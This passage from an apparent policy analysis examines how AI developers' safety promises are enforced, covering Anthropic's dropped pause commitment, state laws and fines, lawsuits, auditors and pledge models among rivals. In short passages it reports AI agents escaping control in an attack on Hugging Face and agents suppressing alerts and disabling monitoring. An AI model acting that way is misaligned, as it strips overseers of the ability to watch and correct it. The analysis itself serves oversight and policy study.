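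Customers can withhold revenue, but only if they hear about the broken promise and care about it more than about the quality of the product. Everyone shares the danger from a rushed model, but only the customer who leaves has to use a worse product. A firm that spends $1 million a year with a developer whose annual revenue is $30 billion provides one thirty-thousandth of that revenue, so it can expect its departure to change nothing. A customer who leaves a company for breaking a safety promise may also end up with one that never made any, and if enough customers did this, developers would learn not to make such promises.

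Investors can withhold money, which frontier developers need in enormous amounts. They also get better information than the public, particularly once a company has filed a prospectus. But a company that abandons a promise to wait will usually earn more, at least for a while, so its investors have little reason to object unless they fear an accident, a lawsuit or damage to the company's reputation.

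Journalists and campaigners can withhold only their approval, so their influence comes from telling the other audiences about a broken promise. They need a breach that they can explain in a headline, preferably one involving a date or a number. They can do little with a vague promise, such as one to "strongly consider" pausing. They also turn to other issues, while a company may profit from an early release for years.

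Legislators can take away a company's freedom to make its own rules, but many are reluctant to do so because they fear losing to China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", as TheWrap reported. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, however, introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligence permanently, and a bill from July would require developers to keep the ability to shut down a dangerous model. But these laws would apply to all developers, whether or not they had kept their promises. That may make the public safer, but it gives an individual company little reason to keep its word. If its rivals' behaviour is going to bring regulation anyway, it might as well break its promise before the law takes effect.

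### What followed the breaches of 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release and to protect the model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

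A zero here means that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had protected its weights. The company may have had good security and said nothing, and an audience can't punish a breach that it can't distinguish from unreported compliance. The audience had also changed by the time the scores came out. The administration that had obtained the promises left office in January 2025, and its successor had little interest in holding companies to them.

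At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made commitments that were easier to check because they had a deadline. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some, including the French developer Mistral, missed the deadline. xAI published a draft in time and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took about six. Investors put billions of dollars into both companies later in 2025.

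The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a framework was also easy to keep. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company near the bottom of that range had still kept its promise, and the public would need an expert to explain what was wrong with its framework.

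In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to its 20%.

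Employees, journalists and legislators all reacted to this breach. OpenAI lost Leike, a prominent researcher, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Five US senators wrote to Altman that July to ask, among other questions, whether the company would honour the commitment. He replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This may have been a larger promise than the original, but it replaced one team's budget with a category that OpenAI could define for itself, and the team did not get the computing power it had been promised. The new promise closely resembles the escapes that Snyder and Borghard describe.

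Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised to publish such reports for significant new models. It issued a short document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August the group published a letter in which 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

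PauseAI had an unusually good case, because the launch was public and the document was missing, but it still took five months to gather its signatures. By then the report had been out for four months. If the campaign had any effect, it was on Google's estimate of how much trouble the next late report would cause. That could be useful, but a developer would need to fear a much larger penalty before it gave up a valuable head start.

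### Anthropic's reversal as a test

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Almost all the mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, according to Mowshowitz, who cites the Wall Street Journal's headline "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Ignorance of the change therefore can't explain the public's response, and the episode was close to a fair test of what a developer loses when everyone can see that it has broken an important promise.

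Anthropic lost no visible revenue when it changed its policy. Its reported run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion on 12 February, twelve days before the new policy took effect, and over $30 billion by 6 April. If any customers left in protest, new business more than made up for them.

These figures can't show that the reversal cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody knows what its revenue would have been otherwise. Going from 14 to 30 in 53 days requires growth of about 1.4% a day, so losing 5% of its revenue over the reversal would have set Anthropic back less than four days, and no outsider would have seen the loss in the totals. Anthropic also had very strong products at the time, and it was in a public confrontation with the US Department of War, in which Mowshowitz thinks it deserves credit for standing up for what it believed. Some customers may have come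 to Anthropic because of that confrontation while others left over the scaling policy.

Still, a penalty large enough to make Anthropic keep its promise would probably have shown up in the figures. It would have had to be about as large as the cost of a pause, which could reach billions of dollars within weeks for a company growing this fast.

The damage to trust is easier to find, though mostly among people who follow AI safety closely. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent, and reports that some outsiders have concluded that all developers' safety commitments are worthless. Ruben Bloom, a critic he quotes, sees a pattern because Anthropic had already abandoned its assurance about not pushing AI capabilities forward.

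How much this distrust hurts Anthropic depends on how much it still wants to be believed. If the value of a promise falls in proportion to trust, as in the earlier worked example, a company that halves people's trust in it also halves the value of its next promise. This does no harm to a company that plans no more promises. If people start to doubt the whole industry, the distrust also harms other developers, who had no say in the decision.

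The loss may be reversible. Mowshowitz has promised that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important to do so, he will say publicly that he was wrong.

Even this attentive audience did not simply want the promise kept. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody, including those who favour a pause, thought Anthropic should stop merely because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, another critic, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. The safety researcher known as davidad defended the change, arguing that voluntary slowdowns no longer had a realistic chance of leading to an international agreement. People judged the reversal largely by whether they thought it wise, and Anthropic had justified it with new information about faster rivals and inconclusive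 tests, which is roughly what Snyder and Borghard would have predicted.

The effect on hiring might matter more to Anthropic than a week of bad press, since Amodei says many of its recruits came because of its responsible practices. To measure that effect, an outsider would need the share of candidates who accepted job offers before and after February, and the number of safety researchers who left. Companies rarely publish such figures, and the public complaints don't show how many people left Anthropic, or turned it down, because of the change.

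### Leaving in protest

A resignation harms a company in a way that a statement can't undo. The person who resigns also gives something up, so a resignation is more informative than a complaint. Jacob Coxon, an AI scientist, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. He warned that people building AI systems knew that the technology "could kill us all" within the decade. Hours later, another Anthropic employee agreed with him and put the chance above 10%.

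Within days, Amodei published his call for a slower pace and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. According to TheWrap, the two men's comments probably spurred him. Amodei gave two other reasons, AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said that day that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the leading companies were probably already moving towards the idea when Coxon resigned. Coxon may have affected the timing or made it harder for Amodei to stay silent, but crediting him with the policy would be a mistake.

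Coxon also wasn't clearly punishing a broken promise, because his warning was about the danger of the whole enterprise and he left more than six months after Anthropic changed its scaling policy. Leike's departure from OpenAI is a better example, because he cited the shortage of computing power that the company had promised to prevent. Within two weeks, OpenAI set up a safety committee of its board, with Altman as a member, but it didn't restore Leike's team.

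In both cases the resignation did more to inform outsiders than to hurt the company. Before Leike spoke, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known that his team was short of computing power. In the earlier model, a departing employee raises the chance of detection, but someone else still has to impose the penalty. The employee also has to be free to speak, which depends on his contract and the law.

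Resignations can make later breaches easier. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 senior researchers would refuse to work on a model that broke a safety promise. While all 30 remain, the company has to worry that they will walk out together and wreck the project. If 15 leave one at a time over a year, the company can replace them with people who don't object, and the next walkout will be half the size. Managers will then find it easier to break the next promise, even though each of the 15 may have made a brave personal sacrifice. The threat of leaving is most effective before anyone has carried it out, and when enough people make it together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

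## Law, auditors and company structure as enforcers

Courts and regulators are more dependable enforcers than the public because punishing breaches is part of their work. They can demand documents from a company and penalise it long after the public has lost interest in its broken promise.

Enforcers can waver too. A prosecutor chooses which cases to bring, and a successor may choose differently. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Even a determined enforcer deters a breach only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company would gain.

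### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, because a company that ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

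The state has limited means of discovering a breach. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The definition of an incident is narrow. The Hugging Face attack may not qualify, since it apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. It would count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The state will publish only anonymised totals, so rivals could not use them to check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments.

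A company can also rewrite the framework it has to obey. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that fails its own test could therefore loosen the rule immediately and disclose the change up to 30 days later.

New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duties from 1 January 2027, but allows 72 hours to report an incident. The text published by the New York State Senate also forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts but does not have to show that the model is safe, which a licence might require. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that, before the law took effect, legislators cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10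 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

Illinois adopted the same fines in July 2026 but also required an annual audit by an independent third party, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) calls a first. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the duty to publish a framework also begins on the later date.

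The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Commission can also test a model itself and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Such an order could cost the company a great deal in sales, but the company could still train the model in California and use it there for research.

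A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to proceed with a model only if they determine its systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped, except that a regulator can now ask how the company reached its decision. Each company still proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

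| Law | Main duty | Who could detect a breach | Maximum fine | Start | What officials can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | The company through its own reports; employees; the public | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and comply with it | The company through its own reports; the public | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure |
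| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and pass through an annual audit | An independent auditor; employees | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Disclosure and an audit |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission, which can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Changes to a model, or its withdrawal from the European market |

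### What a fine is worth to a company this size

Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly passed $65 billion in the summer of 2026. No auditor has confirmed the figure, and a run rate is not a year's actual revenue, but it shows the scale of the penalties. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day, or $124,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Time needed to take in that much |
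|---|---|---|
| New York's fine for each day without a disclosure statement | $1,000 | Half a second |
| Maximum in California, and for a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| New York's original maximum for a later violation | $30 million | 4 hours |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

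A court could find more than one violation of SB 53, but even if it counted each day of a three-month breach separately, the penalties would total about $90 million, or 12 hours of revenue.

The value of a lead of a few months is much harder to estimate. One rough approach is to assume that a company that releases a model three months early sells 10% more during that quarter. On a run rate of $65 billion, that is $1.6 billion in extra revenue. If serving the customers costs half of that, the company gains about $800 million. A fine of $1 million would not deter it. The European maximum would deter it if the company thought its chance of having to pay was more than about 42%.

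A lead may also be worth far more than one quarter's extra sales. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported in November that Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at about $1.4 trillion, below the $2 trillion target reported in September. If an early release raised that valuation by 1%, shareholders would gain $14 billion, about seven times the European fine. So the fine could plausibly stop a company from rushing out an ordinary product, but not from breaking a promise to gain a lead over its rivals.

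A fine based on turnover has the advantage of growing with the company, as does the likely gain from a breach. But the EU uses the previous financial year's turnover, which could be much smaller than the current rate. If a company now earning $65 billion a year took in $10 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $300 million, less than two days of its current revenue.

Small fines may still be useful because someone has to prove the breach before collecting them. A court's finding that a company ignored its own framework would be far harder to dismiss than a campaigner's accusation, and customers and investors could act on it.

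### How penalties can weaken promises

A law that fines companies for departing from their own policies gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a company with $65 billion in turnover is thinking of adding a strict, detailed commitment to its framework. It intends to comply but sees a 10% chance each year of slipping up and incurring the maximum fine. If the maximum is $1 million, the commitment costs an average of $100,000 a year, which the company can ignore. If the maximum is 3% of turnover, the average cost is $195 million a year, and the company's lawyers will ask why it needs the commitment. A rival with a vaguer framework would face less risk of a fine for the same conduct.

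Raising the fine therefore makes companies more likely to keep the promises they have made, but also more reluctant to promise more than the law requires.

Anthropic's handling of its policies fits this pattern. Williams and Freund note that it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. If that document is the framework for legal purposes, Anthropic can depart from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without automatically breaking SB 53. A more innocent explanation is that the statutes require specific contents, while the scaling policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic could not comply with alone. The fact that there are two documents doesn't show which reason mattered more.

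The law still partly applies to the scaling policy despite the separation. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic would be in legal trouble if it claimed to follow the scaling policy while secretly ignoring it, but not if it openly changed the policy.

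Supporters of these laws can reply that legal minimums prevent companies from escaping liability by promising very little. California lists ten subjects a framework must address, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model. New York adds that the description must be "in detail". But neither state sets the level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could discuss all ten subjects at length and still set its threshold very high.

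The EU's minimum is stronger, because companies have to reduce systemic risks whatever their own policies contain. But officials have to decide how much reduction is enough using the same inconclusive tests that Anthropic complained about. Until better tests exist, legislators could limit the damage by fining companies heavily for breaches they conceal and lightly for those they report promptly. Companies would then risk less by making a demanding promise that they might not always keep.

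### Misleading customers and investors

Older laws may threaten developers more than new ones. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, while it was breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

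Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost a defendant $200,000. If the court instead counted each customer who had relied on a misleading statement, a million customers would cost a defendant $2.5 billion, more than the $1.95 billion from a 3% fine on $65 billion. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would directly reduce the incentive for it.

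The case also shows how a company can frustrate an enforcer with legal powers. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. According to his complaint, he received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

Under US law, investors who buy shares in a company's initial public offering can sue over a material false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic sold 5% of its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, buyers would pay $70 billion. If the price fell by 10% when a false claim about safety came to light, they would lose $7 billion, which is 7,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, and could try to recover it. But investors can recover only money they have lost, so they would have no claim over a secret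 breach that made the company more valuable.

Laws against deception work best against breaches that a company conceals. The public can't punish a breach it doesn't know about, but concealing one makes the company liable for deceiving people. A company that reverses a commitment openly, as Anthropic did in February, faces much less legal risk because it tells everyone what it has changed.

These laws also give companies a reason to stay silent, since a company that has never claimed to test its models carefully can't have misled anyone about it. Honest warnings also carry a legal risk. Four non-profit groups sued five AI companies on 12 November and quoted the companies' own leaders on the danger of their products. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups also cited a filing in which Anthropic acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might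 be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. If Anthropic is right, insurers can't be relied on to restrain developers by charging the reckless ones more.

### Asking a court for a halt

The non-profits want an immediate order barring the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. Such an order would halt progress at the frontier and be far stronger than anything SB 53 allows.

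State officials have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. Those eight states want courts to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

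An order against OpenAI alone would have the same weakness as a pause by OpenAI alone, because its rivals could carry on. OpenAI made a similar point in its response to Florida, asking for policies that apply to the entire industry. The order the non-profits want would cover five leading American developers, which would remove much of the pressure they put on one another, though not the pressure from China. But a judge would have to accept that a law about unfair business practices justifies freezing an industry. Until one does, the lawsuit binds nobody, so a company can't count on it when deciding whether to trust a rival's promise.

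### Inspectors, auditors and informants

Amodei proposes making breaches easier to detect by letting outsiders work inside the companies. In September he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators with that access could see when a training run starts, which people outside the company can't. In the earlier example, a racing developer that would gain 10 by breaking its promise had to face a penalty of 100 if the chance of detection was 10%. If evaluators raised that chance to 90%, a penalty of just over 11 would be enough.

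Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses at OpenAI that give some idea of what evaluators could discover. But that review was a trial, whereas Amodei and Altman pledged to give evaluators a permanent presence.

How much a permanent team would add depends on terms the companies control. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle their commitments and publish them, independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". If evaluators need the company's permission to publish, it can suppress their most damaging findings. If it can dismiss them at will, they may hesitate to report anything embarrassing, or lose their access just when the company is about to break its promise. A company that wanted to bind itself could sign a contract for several years, let the evaluators report directly to a regulator, and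 agree to announce immediately if it ended their access, so that dismissing them would serve as a warning.

The audits in Illinois will be harder for a company to cancel, since the law requires them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as audits of a developer's compliance programme. An auditor would therefore check mainly whether the company had followed its own framework, and a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Annual audits are also too infrequent to catch a short breach as it happens. After a six-week pause, an auditor could inspect the computing records, but would not have watched the pause as an on-site monitor could. The company also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and charging the company.

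Outsiders can't rely on a company's automated monitoring either. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In some cases, AI companies disclosed their agents' breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

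Employees are still the people most likely to know about a breach, and SB 53 makes it safer for some of them to report one. If an employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the law or a serious danger, the company may not punish them for it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. Employees can bring these cases themselves, and a judge can order temporary protection while a case continues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes similar rules in Illinois, while New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

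SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps that matter for a promise to slow down. An engineer who starts training runs but has no responsibility for safety incidents may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't cover talking to journalists, so it would not have protected Leike's public complaint about computing power. And it requires an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger. Reporting that managers have quietly dropped a promise that was never in the legal framework may therefore not be protected.

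### Pledges without sanctions

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and promised internal controls over their models and an internal team to make sure the controls work. NDTV Profit's account also mentions outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

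The accord's terms partly overlap with those of the Illinois law. But a company that skips its audit in Illinois faces a fine, however small, while the president decides how to respond if a company ignores the accord. Trump had recently promised never to "stifle" AI, so a company would have little reason to expect him to punish it for moving too fast. The signatories also promised only to control their models, not to develop them more slowly.

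The chemical industry tried a similar arrangement after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Canada's chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. Its American counterpart adopted it in 1988 and required members to take part. In its early years, the American programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties for members that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

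A programme without sanctions can attract the companies that most need a better reputation, and joining may ease some of the pressure on them. The comparison was not an experiment, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure. But it does not support the hope that a shared public pledge will improve conduct by itself.

King and Lenox could do this study only because a separate law made American plants report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they had joined the programme. Nobody could do a similar study of the White House Accord today, because almost all the leading American developers signed it, leaving few others to compare them with, and there is no agreed measure of how safely a company trains its models. The reports required by California and New York could eventually supply part of such a measure, even if the fines for violations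 deter nobody, but the states would have to publish figures for each company instead of anonymised totals.

### Trusts, foundations and shareholders

A company can also try to bind itself by giving power to people who don't profit when it breaks a promise. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, and the company designed the trust to choose a majority of the company's board. That majority could block a model's release or replace a chief executive who insisted on racing.

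The trust's weakness is that the people it restrains may be able to remove its powers. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees can overrule the trust when they act together. Schelling's house buyer would have gained nothing from his bet if he could have cancelled it himself. The trust could still stop a chief executive who wanted to race when his colleagues did not. It offers much less protection if the whole company wants to race, which is more likely when a rival is about to overtake the company.

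When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Before allowing the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI, including that a safety committee at the Foundation could halt the release of a model. OpenAI's managers can't cancel these commitments on their own, because the company made them to officials who can take it to court.

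But the Foundation has conflicts of interest. It held about 26% of OpenAI's shares after the restructuring, so a $100 billion rise in the company's value would make it about $26 billion richer. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board. Bonta is suing the Foundation as well as the company, so he is accusing it of sharing responsibility for conduct it was supposed to restrain.

Legal powers alone may not be enough to enforce a commitment. In 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman, but he was reinstated within five days because the staff threatened to leave. Delaying one model might provoke less resistance than dismissing a popular chief executive, particularly if the company had agreed beforehand on the test that the model had to pass. But employees with valuable shares would still have reason to fight a long delay.

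Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. In Delaware, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce this duty. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that would be $28 billion of shares. Once a company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a listing would let a small group of investors challenge a decision to abandon a safety promise. They would probably lose if the directors had no personal conflict of interest and could show that they had considered the public purpose, because the law leaves the balance largely to the directors' judgement.

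## Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected less careful rivals to carry on. Stricter courts or a more independent board would not have changed that expectation. Under a conditional pledge, a company promises to slow down only if enough of its competitors make the same promise, so it never has to slow down alone.

### Four developers and one pledge

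Suppose four developers are equally advanced. Each gains 5 if they all slow down, because they avoid a dangerous rush and nobody loses ground. Each gets 0 if they all race. For simplicity, assume a developer that slows down loses 8 whether one rival races or all three do. A developer that races while the other three slow down gets either 3 or 9, depending on how much it values winning.

| | The other three slow down | The others race |
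|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 5 | −8 |
| Race | 3 or 9 | 0 |

If the figure is 3, each developer wants to do whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Carlsmith compares his example of two countries racing to build superintelligence to a stag hunt. The developers could still end up racing. If a developer thinks the others will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 5*p* − 8(1 − *p*) from slowing down and 3*p* from racing, so it slows down only if *p* is above 80%. It would have to be about 93% sure of each rival separately.

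A pledge that takes effect only when all four have signed removes this risk. If anyone refuses, the pledge never takes effect, and a developer that signed gets 0, the same as if it had not signed. If all four sign, each gets 5 and none wants to give that up for 3. The pledge needs no penalty, although each developer still has to know that the others have signed and that they understand the danger as it does.

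If the figure is 9, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that label to the industry. Each developer will sign, because its signature helps to slow the other three, and then cheat, because cheating yields 9 and complying yields 5. If they all cheat, they all get 0. The gain from cheating is 4, so the expected penalty has to exceed 4 to deter it. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, the actual penalty has to exceed 8, and if they detect one in ten, it has to exceed 40.

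Part of the penalty for breaking a pledge can be that the pledge ends. Suppose the developers face the same choice every year, and once they catch one cheating, the others race for good. If they always catch it within the year, cheating brings 9 once, while keeping the pledge brings 5 a year. Keeping it is then better as long as the chance of facing the same choice the next year is above 4/9, or 44%. If they catch a cheat only half the time, that chance has to be above 62%. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race has little to fear from retaliation, because it doesn't expect another year.

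Requiring every signature gives each developer a veto. If each of four developers is 90% likely to sign, the pledge takes effect about 66% of the time. With ten developers, that falls to 35%. Accepting three signatures out of four would make the pledge easier to start, but if the payoff from racing against slow rivals is 9, each developer would prefer to be the one that stays out.

Real developers probably don't all face the same payoffs. A developer whose leaders think the danger is imaginary may see no gain in a joint slowdown and refuse to sign, whatever the penalty. A conditional pledge reassures developers that already want a joint slowdown, but it can't make others want one.

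### Pausing when anyone fails a test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) contains the most detailed design for a joint promise among AI companies, a scheme with five steps. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. The other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models. The first developer, perhaps with outside help, then finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

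Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who enforces it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Nobody can reliably check compliance; developers can design tests that their models will pass |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through a contract with penalties | It may break competition law; a developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
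| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every member's models | Developers may not trust a single body with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Laws take time to pass; companies may lobby to weaken them; the regulator may be reluctant to act |

They would accept voluntary pausing only as a stopgap and eventually want a legal requirement. Until then they favour the mutual auditor, which they think is useful and achievable. An auditor can tell every member about a failed test without the competitors having to talk to each other. It also applies the same standard to all of them, so no company can claim that a rival failed only because its test was unusually strict.

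Alaga and Schuett's scheme doesn't specify what result counts as a failure, or how similar two models must be for one developer's failure to stop another's work. These gaps would have mattered after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training, but Anthropic said its own guardrails made a pause unnecessary. In September, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A mutual auditor could have decided in July whether the two companies' models were similar enough for both to stop.

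A joint trigger also causes more false alarms. Suppose each of four developers tests its models every quarter, and a safe model has a 5% chance of failing. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If the auditor must confirm each failure with an equally reliable, independent second test, the chance falls to about 4%. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring two failures catches only 81%.

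Developers may also trigger a pause dishonestly. Alaga and Schuett point out that a leader could do it to hold back its competitors, and a laggard could do it to catch up. They recommend open testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably take several teams. Requiring the developer whose model failed to stay paused longest would also help, because a false alarm would then set that developer back the most.

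If developers keep improving their methods on smaller models during a pause, they may make a sudden leap when they resume large training runs. Alaga and Schuett therefore want pauses to restrict capabilities research as well as releases, although research is the hardest activity for outsiders to observe.

### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether developers would make and keep safety agreements that carried a penalty. In its model, two developers race through many rounds of work. A careful developer pays for precautions in each round and moves at normal speed. A careless one skips them and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The two share the market in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large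 prize, which they split if they tie.

In their main example, precautions reduce the payoff by 1 per round, and skipping them increases speed by 50%. The market is worth 4 per round, and the prize is 10,000 for finishing the race, which takes 100 rounds at normal speed. Their formulas give these average payoffs per round for different risks of disaster.

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
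|---|---|---|
| Careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless, 20% risk | 122 | 62 |
| Careless, 60% risk | 61 | 31 |
| Careless, 75% risk | 38 | 19 |
| Careless, 90% risk | 15 | 8 |

At a 60% risk, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being careless whatever the other does, even though each would get a payoff of 51 if both were careful and only 31 if both were careless. At 75% they are in a stag hunt, in which neither has a reason to become careless if both are careful. They may still both be careless, because a careful developer gets almost nothing if its rival is careless. At 90% the danger usually makes them careful without any agreement.

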